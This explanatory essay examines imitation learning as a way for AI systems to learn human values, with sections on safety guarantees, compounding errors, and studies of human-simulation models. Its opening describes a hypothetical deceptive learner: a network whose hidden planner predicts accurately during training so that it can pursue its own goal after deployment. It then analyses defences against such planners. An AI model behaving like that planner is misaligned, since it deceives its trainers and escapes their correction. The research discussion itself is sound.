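Imitation training works by repeated small corrections. A neural network receives a situation and gives a probability to each possible action. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to what the person really did. After many rounds, two quite different networks could fit the data equally well:

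- One works out how the person would behave and outputs that.
- The other contains a planner with a goal of its own. The planner has worked out that it is in training and that any wrong prediction will lead to changes in its parameters. It therefore predicts the person accurately for now, so that it can pursue its own goal once people start to rely on the system.

Tests during training can't distinguish a deceptive learner from a non-deceptive one, because both give the same answers. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that a deceptive learner might arise, not that it was the more likely result.

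Cohen and Hutter doubt that the planner would come to believe all this. Training favours the planner only if it helps the network predict the next action. The planner doesn't need to believe that the world continues after the current computation, or that it is a machine on Earth, to do that. They grant that a planner could have these beliefs, but say that such a planner would be a much less natural product of training.

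Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the planner could survive training. The network must contain some part that works out what a person would do. In training, the planner only has to approve whatever this part produces, and they write that "A rock could do that." A fixed "yes" is simpler than a planner that always chooses yes, so training should replace the planner with the fixed "yes". The planner can't prevent this by behaving well, because it has only one acceptable option in each round and so can't control how its parameters change.

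The planner and the part that imitates people might share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this with a network trained to recognise both pictures and music. If its trainers stop giving it music, its ability to recognise music will fade as the shared parameters adapt to pictures. They expect the planner to fade in the same way, but they admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

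This reply assumes that a separate part of the network already imitates people well without the planner, which may be false early in training, when the network is less accurate. If the network instead predicts people by having a capable planner work out what they will do, removing the planner would make the predictions worse. Further training might then make the planner better at predicting what people do without making its goals any more human.

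At the other extreme, a network that gave every human action exactly the right probability would have no errors to correct, so the adjustments would average zero. Only random variation, or an added pressure towards simpler networks, would then gradually remove the planner. Cohen and Hutter's reply works best for a network that is already very accurate but still improving.

### A learner that asks when it is unsure

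In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) try to guarantee safety mathematically. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake. Those guarantees would suit a driving system that gets a new car after every crash, but not one with only one car. If the learner can't start again, one mistake may lead it into situations that the person it imitates would never have been in, where that person's past behaviour is a poor guide.

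Their learner never stops training. It can ask the person to choose at any time, and it decides whether to do so as follows:

1. It keeps a list of possible models of the person, each with a weight. A model gains weight relative to the others when it gave a higher probability to what the person did.
2. It takes only the leading models seriously. A model counts if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
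3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives to that action, and it takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the person.

Suppose there are two leading models of the man. One gives a probability of 0.9 to his picking the videos and 0.1 to the book, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The learner plays a video with probability 0.6, picks the book with probability 0.1 and asks him with probability 0.3. If a third leading model predicted that he would smash the television, the learner still wouldn't smash it, because the other two models give that a probability of zero. A bad model can make the learner ask more often, but it can't make the learner act, as long as an accurate model is among the leaders.

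This also defends against hidden planners by limiting what they could accomplish. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post introducing the paper, Cohen explains that a model containing one would have to disagree with the accurate model to do any harm, and that the disagreement would lead the learner to ask. He adds that this may not make hidden planners easy to eliminate in practice.

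Cohen and colleagues tried the method in a simulated travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three clients. She chooses four features of each restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching his tastes. The learner started with about half a million models of the employee, one of which was correct by design. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Clients wanted a restaurant in three eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with about 4% of the decisions.

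The theorems cover much more general cases. They use *w* for the weight that the accurate model has at the start and |A| for the number of possible actions:

- With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the accurate model is always among the leaders.
- If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| · α⁻³ · (24/*w* + 12). The sum is finite, so the learner asks less and less often, although it may never stop completely.
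- While the accurate model is among the leaders, the learner's own choices become ever closer to the person's.
- An event that would be extremely unlikely if the person made every choice is also unlikely when the learner takes over.

The last result comes closest to Christiano's "never does anything you wouldn't do". It doesn't require a limit on how bad a mistake could be, which existing theory usually assumed.

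However, the guarantees are numerically weak. Suppose there are two actions, the accurate model starts with a weight of 1%, and α is 0.01%. The accurate model stays among the leaders with probability at least 99%. But even over a single step, the bound on the probability of a bad event is uninformative unless the person's own chance of causing it is below roughly one in 10⁷³⁰⁰⁰. The bound is more useful for things the person would never do. Those can happen only if the accurate model drops out of the leaders, which has a probability of at most 1%. Reducing that 1% to one in a million would require making α 10,000 times smaller, which would make the limit on how much the learner asks 10¹² times larger.

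The learner may do far better than these bounds suggest, as it did at the travel agency. If all the models there started with equal weight, the formula limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the true figure can't have been much more than 487. Cohen and colleagues say there may be stronger results that they failed to find.

The assumptions are a more serious limitation. An accurate model of the person must be on the list from the start, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. The designers must also set α well below *w*, and the paper can't offer general guidance on estimating *w*. The results about unlikely events also require the world and the person to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. People may respond differently if they know that a machine is writing to them.

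When the paper appeared, Christiano also objected that practical training methods seem to search for one good model and run only that. Running many models so that they can disagree could greatly increase the computation needed to use the system.

The same idea is relevant to systems that plan for a learned objective. A common safeguard is to penalise a system for straying too far from a model of human behaviour as it pursues a reward. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, all the leading language models of the time worked like this. But they show that the safeguard is unreliable if the model of human behaviour is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A predictor that is unsure what the person would do has to give some probability to things he would never do, and a planner can exploit that. They propose the principle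 "Don’t do anything I mightn’t do" instead. For the man's assistant, this would mean planning freely among the things he might do, and asking him about everything else.

### The cost of a good copy

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked Cohen in 2019 whether anyone could build an accurate enough copy of a person in time. A system that plays chess doesn't need to understand people, and one that drives a car needs only a rough idea of them. But a copy has to capture a person in detail for any task, because nobody knows which details are safe to leave out. Dai therefore expected that a copy accurate enough to be safe would need far more data and computing power than other AI systems of similar ability. If he is right, dangerous systems will arrive before safe copies can counter them.

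Cohen conceded the point about chess but not about taking over the world. A system that tried to take over would have to predict how people would resist it in many imagined situations, while a copy only has to model a few people in the situations they actually meet. He also thought a copy could be moderately wrong about human values without causing a catastrophe. Complete indifference to human life, for example, would be an extreme error in a model of an ordinary person.

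Dai had a related worry that a copy might concentrate on irrelevant quirks, such as a picture that reminds someone of an old memory and changes his decision, instead of on people's values and reasoning. Cohen replied that ignoring quirks would be fairly safe, because the task usually influences what people do more than quirks do. That may be true of writing code or filling in a spreadsheet, but in value learning it is often unclear what counts as a quirk. The man's theory about his parents might have come from an old photograph, and a system that left out the theory for that reason would have decided that his level 2 judgement was a mistake. To separate a person's values from his errors, the system would again need the normative assumption that copying seemed to make unnecessary.

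### Can anyone check the copy?

Dai also objected that nobody would understand a learned copy. If a huge amount of computation produced it, it might be too convoluted for people to tell whether it would respond to a new kind of situation as a person would. They could compare its answers with human ones only on questions they had thought to ask.

Cohen agreed that nobody should use a system produced by a completely uncontrolled search, such as simulated evolution. But he thought imitation was less risky than other kinds of learning. There may be many strange ways to win a game, each with different effects on the world, but a predictor affects the world only through its predictions, and training forces these to be close to what people really do. He added that Dai's objection seemed to apply to every proposal for making AI safe. Dai agreed and said this was one reason for his general pessimism.

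Cohen's answer is convincing for situations like those in the training data, where a strange method that gives the right predictions does no harm. It is weaker for new situations, because training has not tested the predictions there, and two methods that matched on the training data may give different predictions.

Christiano took a more relaxed view in a separate exchange with Dai, about a system built from learned imitations of people. He compared it to a toaster, which someone can sensibly use after watching an ordinary engineer build it and seeing that it makes toast, even without a theory of how engineers design things. Dai replied that people have a lot of experience with toasters and nothing comparable with imitations of human thought. He added that a system might behave well over short periods and still go wrong over long ones, particularly if its designers built it from imitations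 of short-term human behaviour. To get comparable evidence about an imitation, someone would have to spend years comparing its judgements with those of the person it copies, as that person's life and opinions changed.

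## What happens when the copy is not exact?

The case for copying a person depends on a good copy, and Christiano rejected his copycat because he didn't think machines could produce one. *Against mimicry* gives an example in which the best available copy is completely useless, rather than a slightly worse version of the person.

### A robot that learns to fail

In *Against mimicry*, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, in about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

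To train the robot as a copy, its designers need a number for how far its behaviour is from the person's. A common choice is the KL divergence, which measures how much more probable the robot's actions are for the robot than for the person, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over what the robot does. If R(*x*) and H(*x*) are the probabilities that the robot and the human do *x*, it is:

D(R‖H) = Σ R(*x*) · ln(R(*x*) / H(*x*))

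A perfect copy scores zero. A robot that always fails scores ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats (units of natural logarithm). A robot that stacks the blocks slowly, even occasionally, scores infinity, because the person never takes ten seconds and H(*x*) is therefore zero. Of these inexact copies, the robot that always fails has the best score.

Christiano mentions two other natural measures, and both give the same ranking:

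| Measure | Always fails | Always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing in a trial | 5% | 0% |
| KL divergence from robot to person | 3.0 nats | Infinite |
| How often an ideal judge who sees one trial can tell which of them it was | 97.5% | 100% |

The KL divergence can also be taken in the other direction, averaging over what the person does. Ordinary training on recordings of people minimises this version. Here it can't rank the two robots, because neither ever stacks the blocks in three seconds, which makes it infinite for both. If the designers ignore the infinite term, the rest still favours the robot that always fails.

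Even if the person succeeded slowly on rare occasions, that would hardly help. Suppose he stacks the blocks in ten seconds once in a million trials. A robot that always stacks slowly then scores about 13.8 nats, still much worse than 3.0, and the best-scoring mixture stacks the blocks about once in 50,000 trials.

The designers want slow success, which the person never shows them. They could record only whether the blocks end up stacked, so that a slow success counts as a success. But that means deciding that the collapse matters and the seven extra seconds don't, which they can't infer from the recordings alone. Christiano saw no easy and principled way around this. It is another case where a learner needs a normative assumption.

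Judgements can raise the same difficulty. Suppose someone asks the man with the videos whether he stands by his wish to read. He usually gives a considered answer that draws on memories the system doesn't have, but one time in twenty he shrugs and says he doesn't know. The system can copy the shrug exactly, but its considered answers always differ from his in some detail. If every detail counts, the system copies him best by always shrugging. To avoid this, someone has to specify which differences between answers matter.

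Christiano suggested falling back on maximisation. The system could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could choose actions that a rater would score highly as reproductions of the intended behaviour. He thought this was sensible and the only response researchers understood at the time, but he hoped to avoid some of its problems. Maximisation also loses much of the appeal of copying, because a system that searches for high scores may find actions that no person would take.

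Cohen replied in 2019 that an imitator might fail like the robot if it had too little data or predicted poorly, but that a good imitator would learn every human skill it was capable of learning. He agreed that a system that solved the task its own way would be better, if someone could make it safe.

His reply works better for typing than for stacking blocks. A program can produce any sentence a person can, so it has no limitation like the robot's slow hands, and more data should bring it closer to the person. Christiano later said that his argument was mostly about copying people who have a lot of help from AI systems. Such a person might put hours of computation into one answer, and a copy that uses less computation couldn't reproduce that work step by step. The man's unaided opinions about his evenings should be easier to match, as long as the system knows enough about him.

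### Small errors over a long task

A copy that is right nearly every time can still do badly if it acts for long enough. Ross and Bagnell (2010) explained why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Standard training treats each situation as independent of the copy's earlier actions, but those actions help determine what it faces next. One mistake can take the copy into situations the person was never in, where it is more likely to make another.

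Suppose the copy errs with probability ε in the situations the person gets into. If the loss per step is at most 1, the copy's expected extra loss over *T* steps can be as high as *T*²ε. *T* is squared because the copy has *T* chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* steps.

Suppose an assistant chooses the man's evenings for him and errs 1% of the time. If its mistakes don't affect later evenings, it will get an average of 0.3 evenings wrong in a 30-day month and fewer than four in a year. If the first mistake spoils every later evening, the averages rise to about 4 in a month and 269 in a year. For example, the assistant might play a video one evening when the man would have gone on with his novel. By the next evening he has lost track of the plot, and none of the recordings show what he does in that situation.

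The remedy is to ask the person about the situations that the copy gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. The person does the task, and the system trains on the recordings.
2. The system does the task, and the person says what he would have done in each situation it reached.
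3. The system trains again on all the data so far, and returns to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, the designers keep the version that does best in tests.

With this method, the extra loss grows roughly in proportion to *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the loss if the person takes over straight afterwards. A driver who has drifted towards the verge can steer back within seconds, so *u* is small. If even the person can't recover, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the extra loss again grows quadratically with *T*.

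The method also relies on the person staying the same while he answers. If a year of badly chosen videos has changed his tastes, he may approve of the evenings that the assistant's mistakes produced, and his corrections would then teach the assistant to repeat those mistakes.

Researchers later found conditions under which the growth disappears. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra about the logarithmic loss, the usual penalty in training language models. At each step, the penalty is −ln of the probability the model gave to what the person did. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the penalties add up to −ln of the probability the model gave to the whole sequence.

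If one of the candidate models is exactly right about the person, the distance between the copy's sequences and the person's has a limit that doesn't depend on their length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance is at most:

2 · ln(|Π| / δ) / *n*

Here |Π| is the number of candidate models and *n* is the number of recorded sequences. With a million models, 10,000 recordings and δ at 1%, the copy's average quality, on any scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 0.06 below the person's, whether a sequence has ten steps or ten thousand. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, because it applies to a given error per step, while longer recordings give the learner more steps to learn from.

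Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantees for a learner that asks when unsure needed the same assumption, that an accurate model is available from the start. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the growth returns without this assumption. Even if some candidate is close to the person, training may pick one whose squared distance from him is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. Any method that adds up a penalty for each step has this weakness in the worst case. Other methods avoid it in theory but need an impractical amount of computation. The logarithmic loss can also become infinite when a model rules out something the person does, as happened with the robot.

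A value learner will probably be in this less favourable position. Rohatgi and colleagues mention missing information as one cause, as when the expert's choices depend on the whole history but the model does not use it. The man's suspicion of his parents, for instance, depends on his childhood, which is not in any record of his evenings.

How quickly errors build up also depends on the kind of action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors seem to build up more slowly when a system picks from separate options, such as words. For continuous movements, like those of a robot arm, they can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this. People express judgements mostly in words, so a value learner has the easier problem in this respect.

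Errors can also add up from one level of reflection to the next, which is a practical argument for a low limit. Suppose a system predicts each of the man's judgements from the one below it, and is right 90% of the time when its prediction for the level below was right. It will get all the levels right 73% of the time in a stack of three, and 35% of the time in a stack of ten.

Even with three levels, an error in the copy can change which option wins. In the example of the man's evenings, he discounted his level 1 objection to the videos by two thirds at level 2, and after level 3 the videos beat the book by 4.5 to 4. If the copy had put that discount at 0.4, the videos would have scored 3.9 and the book would have won.

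### Predicting choices and making them

The best-known attempt to build a general copy of human decision-making is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, and Nature published the final version in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained an existing language model further on records of 160 psychological experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and over 10 million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It did this better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* puts its accuracy at up to 64%.

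Predicting a person's next choice is much easier than acting in their place. Suppose the man watches videos every evening until 1 July and then gives them up for good. A rule that predicts he will do the same as yesterday is wrong on only one evening of the year, because his actual choice corrects it the next day. But if the rule chose what he did each evening from January on, he would still be watching videos in December, because it would be repeating its own previous choice instead of his.

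*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on three tasks, both at predicting choices and at playing by itself. In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, one that pays off 80% of the time and one that pays off 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds swap without warning. Centaur predicted choices in this game better than the language model it came from. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the worse option to the end. The choices it predicted came from a simple mathematical model of learning, not from people, so this result is weaker evidence about copying humans.

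The other two tasks used human data. In one, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more rounds left to use what they find. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but it didn't show this pattern when it played alone. In the other, a card-sorting test that Centaur hadn't trained on, players must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people do, and a specialised model did better at both predicting and producing choices.

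Science (2025) reported other critics' complaints that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond faster than any human. This resembles Krueger's worry that a system might learn how people plan but miss the limits on their planning, although a superhuman memory for digits is harmless by comparison.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls this line of work a move towards a model of behaviour without cognition. That may not matter for a copy used only in familiar situations. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, provided it behaves as people do. How the copy works matters more in new situations, because if a system gets the right answers by a different process from people's, we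 have less reason to expect it to keep getting them. The card-sorting result suggests that Centaur has this problem.

### Copies of particular people

Centaur learns how people in general behave in experiments, but a value learner has to match one particular person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of this. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which shows how consistent each person's answers are.

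The researchers then gave a language model what each participant had said, apart from the answers it had to predict, and told it to imitate that person. The original version of 2024 reached about 85% of people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. On 150 questions from the survey, it gave these results:

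| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 35% |
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Imitate from demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Imitate from the interview | 69.4% |
| Imitate from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Train a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

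With all the material, the imitations matched participants' original answers 92% as well as the participants' own second answers did. Giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75%. Measured from that baseline, which is a fairer comparison, the imitations closed about two thirds of the gap to participants' second answers.

The last row is a problem for exact imitation because about one answer in five changed within two weeks. A perfect copy of the man on the first day would disagree with him two weeks later nearly as often as the imitations did. Some of those changes were probably carelessness and some were real changes of mind, but a target made up of whatever people say doesn't distinguish between them.

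The imitations did much worse on the economic games, in which people made choices such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts gave 0.21. So two hours of interview plus survey answers did not help the model predict what a particular person would do with money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves and what they say they value, but not how this turns into behaviour.

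This gap matters for a value learner, which has to handle both the man's level 0 habit and his level 1 wish about it. If a system interviewed him and took his answers at face value, it might learn that he thinks of himself as a reader and still fail to predict how he spends his evenings. It would know the wish but have a poor idea of the habit.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building such copies, called digital twins, of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. In early tests the twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% of people's own consistency. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to join 19 new studies and had the twins answer the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, ranging from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation.

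Peng and colleagues scored each answer by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833. On average the twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. On this measure, hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the demographic facts.

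Personal information helped more with telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins, 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.08 for twins given no personal information. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

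Park and colleagues' results look better partly because they used a stronger model and different data. With demographic facts alone, their imitations agreed more with a generic model's answers than with the person's, as Peng and colleagues had also found. With the interviews and surveys, the imitations matched the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64%. The questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks about familiar public issues, while Peng and colleagues deliberately included new material. A question like "Do you stand by your wish to be a reader?" is at least as unlike the usual survey questions as that material was, so Peng and colleagues' weaker results may be the better guide.

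Both projects found that the copies were too rational in economic terms. In Park and colleagues' games, the copies' choices were closer than real people's to the ones that earn the most money, and neither interviews nor further training removed this error. Averaging over many people wouldn't cancel it out, as it would a random error.

### Groups and individuals

Some of the most encouraging results concern groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests how well a small model that can run on a laptop predicts different groups' survey answers. The model got the direction of the differences between groups right in 84.3% of cases, compared with 82.9% for Claude Opus 5, 80.9% for Opus 5.5 and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On opinion surveys, about 6 in 100 of the small model's simulated respondents would have had to change their answers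 to match the real distribution. The Claude models did better on new questions, with between 3 and 4 in 100, compared with nearly 5 for the small model.

The small model uses no interviews or records of individuals, so these numbers don't show that it could copy any particular person. Suppose 60% of people in the man's position would stand by their wish to read and 40% would drop it. A system that answered at random in those proportions would match the group's split, but it would agree with individuals only 52% of the time on average. A system that predicted everyone would stand by the wish would agree with individuals 60% of the time, but its estimate of the split would be badly wrong.

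Even the twins' group averages were only moderately accurate, differing from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculated that asking ten people would give about as good an estimate of the human averages. Park and colleagues' best imitations without extra training exaggerated the effects in the five experiments about fivefold.

A survey company may need only a good match with the group. But a system that learned the man's values that way would treat him as a typical member of his group, and it would consider his theory about his parents only to the extent that other people shared it.

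### Judgements about one's own preferences

A target of limited depth would require predicting what a particular person will judge about his own preferences. None of these experiments tests this directly, and there appears to be no published test of it. Kanwal and Tran come close by formally defining reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when he looks back on it with the preferences he has at the end. But they leave open how to find out what he would say, and they note that any method involves normative commitments.

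The lottery experiment at Ohio State suggests a possible test. A researcher could give a model a record of everything a participant did before he saw which of his choices broke the rules he had asked for, and have it predict whether he would change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict unresolved.

The researcher would need to compare the model with simple baselines. Always predicting that people would change the choice would have been right in 47% of the conflicts. Predicting the most common response for each rule would have been right in about 58%, without any information about the person. A model that scored 60% would therefore have learned almost nothing about individuals, however well it predicted their ordinary opinions. The researcher would also have to recruit new participants, since the original results may be in a language model's training data.

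It would be worth repeating the questions after two weeks, as Park and colleagues did, to see how often people agree with themselves at each level. If the man's level 2 answers matched his earlier ones only 60% of the time, no copy could reliably do much better, and a system's estimate of his level 2 judgement would reflect little more than his mood on the day.

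## Would a perfect copy of human judgement be good enough?

Suppose researchers overcome all these difficulties and build a system that agrees with the man about his evenings in every situation he could face, at levels 0, 1 and 2. Steiner thinks even this would fall short. In the discussion below *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he considered an AI system that did exactly what a human would do in its place, or exactly what a human would mark as correct when preparing its training data, and wrote, "I would consider that a failure". The second case covers a planner that copies only people's verdicts.

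### Learning the mistakes along with the language

In *Learning Normativity*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski explains part of the problem through how children learn to speak. The adults around them make mistakes, so children have to work out which of the things they hear are correct. They pick up some errors, but on the whole they learn the language. A language model trained only to predict text instead has to learn how often people write each thing, mistakes included.

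Suppose writers spell "definitely" correctly 95% of the time and write "definately" the other 5%. A perfect copy of these writers would also misspell the word 5% of the time, so a system that always spelled it correctly would be a worse copy.

A system that uses whichever form is most common will copy some mistakes. It would get "definitely" right, but if most writers spelled "supersede" with a *c*, it would too. That spelling would still be a mistake, because nearly all of those writers would accept the correction if someone showed them a dictionary. The same is true of the man's evenings, because he regards what he does most often as an error.

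Demski argues that no single source settles what correct English is. Texts contain errors, the rules that people can state have exceptions, and speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. All of these are good evidence of correct usage, but correct usage can differ from any of them, and almost everyone still learns it. A commenter suggested that the difficulty comes mainly from language changing, and that the Académie française, the official authority on French, could write a fairly good set of rules if French stopped changing. Demski replied that the difficulty would remain even if English stopped changing today, because people still couldn't state all the rules and would make mistakes about the ones they did state.

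He wants AI systems to use the same approach to learn what people should do. He thinks imitation would get them "99% of the way there", but not all the way, because people "don't perfectly endorse their own reactions". He leaves open whether 99% is close enough for safety.

The best reply is that a copy of someone's judgement also copies his ability to correct himself. Demski himself notes that people are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it. Suppose a writer makes mistakes in five of every 100 sentences and catches four of them on rereading. A copy that always rereads its work will hand over only one mistake per 100 sentences, although it has no skill that the writer lacks. Similarly, a copy of the man could start to put on a video, remember that he wishes he were a reader, and suggest the book. It could also think about his parents for longer than he ever has.

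Rereading helps less each time, because the mistakes that remain are increasingly ones the writer doesn't recognise. He and his copy can both look up "supersede" in a dictionary, but they have no such reference for whether he is right to blame his parents.

The reply is also a better defence of imitation than of bounded depth. A copy that noticed a slip at level 2 by reflecting further would be using a level 3 judgement, which a target that stops at level 2 excludes. The designers would have to either let the copy reflect as the man could or keep the limit.

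### When people are out of their depth

Steiner distinguishes three things people might mean when they say that a system trained on human answers to moral questions "generalises well":

1. It predicts people's answers to more questions of the same kind. Most research on sorting images or sentences into categories aims at this.
2. It predicts people's answers to questions that arise in new situations. Steiner compares this to training a system to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary, and then showing it 21 and 33. In binary, 21 is 10101, with five digits like the largest numbers in the training data. But 33 is 100001, which has six, so the system has to have learned how binary works.
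3. It gives better answers than the people it learned from. A system might watch people play Atari games and end up playing better than they do. To manage this, it needs some idea of what the players were trying to do and how they fell short, and programmers usually write that part by hand.

Getting better at predicting people's answers to familiar questions doesn't automatically make a system better at predicting their answers to unfamiliar ones, or at improving on those answers. A perfect copy of human judgement would predict people's answers to every question, but it could never improve on them.

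This matters most in new situations, where people themselves may answer badly. Wei Dai calls such weaknesses "human safety problems". In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he points out that machine learning systems often fail under distribution shift, when they face situations unlike the ones they learned from, and he sees no reason to think human values are different. Even an AI system that was trying to help people could unintentionally lead them into such situations, and people's moral development may not keep up with the powers that AI gives them.

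Dai gave an example in the comments on another post. You are playing a game on a very powerful computer, and you discover that a species of apparently conscious creatures has evolved inside it. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter whether you save it first, if you never intend to load it again? If two identical copies are running on the same computer, is it acceptable to delete one? Few people have instincts they could trust on these questions. Never switching anything off isn't a safe answer either, because the game might use resources that could do far more good elsewhere.

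Dai was replying to the commenter cousin_it, who thought reflection was more dangerous than instinct. If a grand theory implies that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, the gut feeling against killing protects everyone. This is a good argument for limiting the depth of reflection, because each further level gives a theory another chance to override that feeling. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but he thought people could only try to get better at it. He later suggested treating instinct and reflection as checks on each other. Limiting depth keeps the instincts, but it doesn't help with the creatures in the game, because people's instincts about them have little basis.

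The system could ask people whenever it was unsure. A commenter on Steiner's post proposed finding every reasonable way to extend a person's past answers, constructing cases where these extensions disagree, and asking the person about them until little doubt remains. This method is sensible for everyday questions. For strange ones, Steiner feared that the system would ask people the questions they answer worst and then treat their answers as strong evidence. The extensions tend to disagree about cases far from ordinary life, where people have no reliable opinions because the cases are so unfamiliar. People may also say foolish things about remote situations for immediate reasons, such as protecting their self-image.

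The commenter had quoted an essay that shows how much the extensions can differ. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow moral rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. In the essay's joking examples, utilitarianism taken to an extreme would have us cover the universe with rats on heroin, and religious belief would have us spend all our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. A system couldn't learn which of these outcomes people would accept, if either, from any number of ordinary answers about charity.

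One objection to all this is that a sensible person knows when he is out of his depth, so a perfect copy of him would too. Steiner comes close to this reply in the comments on *Goodhart*, the last post in his series on value learning. A reader said that we already trust our own future judgements in strange situations because we have no alternative. Steiner answered that he would not trust his, especially if someone had chosen the situation to make his judgements strange. He would trust a good AI system to look at such a situation and stay away from it. If the system worked by imitating human reasoning, it would have to imitate the caution he had just shown.

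A copy therefore has some protection if the person it copies is cautious, but very little if they are reckless. The reader pointed out, though, that avoiding unfamiliar options isn't always possible. The future differs from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies, and sometimes every option is unfamiliar.

### The limits of human skill

We already have "plenty of humans", as Steiner writes in another post, *Supervised learning and self-modeling*, so a system that only does what they do would not deliver the main promise of AI. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Perfect prediction alone would have left it about as strong as the players in its training data.

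Go and chess have fixed goals, so it is clear what playing them better than a human means, but it is less clear what it would mean to handle an ethical dilemma better than a human. Steiner argues that people can look at their own values and find that they fall short of their own standards, as when someone wishes he were more generous. On this view, an answer is better than human if it better reflects the kind of person people wish they were, so a system can't aim at better ethics without learning meta-preferences.

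Steiner considers several ways of getting such answers from a language model. The simplest is to train it on the answers of people who have thought carefully about ethics. One such system, Delphi, learned to label ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but to label it as understandable after a fight. This method still copies people, though more carefully chosen ones, so it is good enough only if their ethics are about as good as ethics can get.

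The designers could also find the direction in which expert answers differ from ordinary ones and push the model further along it. Steiner tests the idea on arithmetic. If the experts differ because they have learned to carry the 1 when adding, pushing further means carrying it twice. He thinks the method makes more sense for ethics, if the model already represents different degrees of ethical skill. But the experts' answers would also differ in many other ways, such as style, and the method would exaggerate those too.

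Another option is to have the model grade its own answers. This may help more in ethics than in arithmetic, where a model that can't add is no better at marking sums than at doing them. When people look back on a moral choice, they often see something they missed when making it, and a model trained on their writing may have learned to do the same. Steiner still doubted that the method would work, because training would push the model to exploit quirks in its own grading.

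Supporters of imitation can reply that a copy could get more done than a person without having better judgement. A copy of the man that thought a thousand times faster would get through ten years of thinking in less than four days. Many copies could also check one another's work.

Steiner rates this reply fairly well. In *Goodhart*, he considers a system that imitates human patterns of thought, but faster, for longer and somewhat better. Such a system would be sensitive to many human preferences. People could express a limited but perhaps crucial set of meta-preferences to it, and its human-like judgement would help it avoid extremes. He expects it to avoid most actions that are obviously bad, and to do so more reliably than people do, which he calls "not a ringing endorsement, but it's a start".

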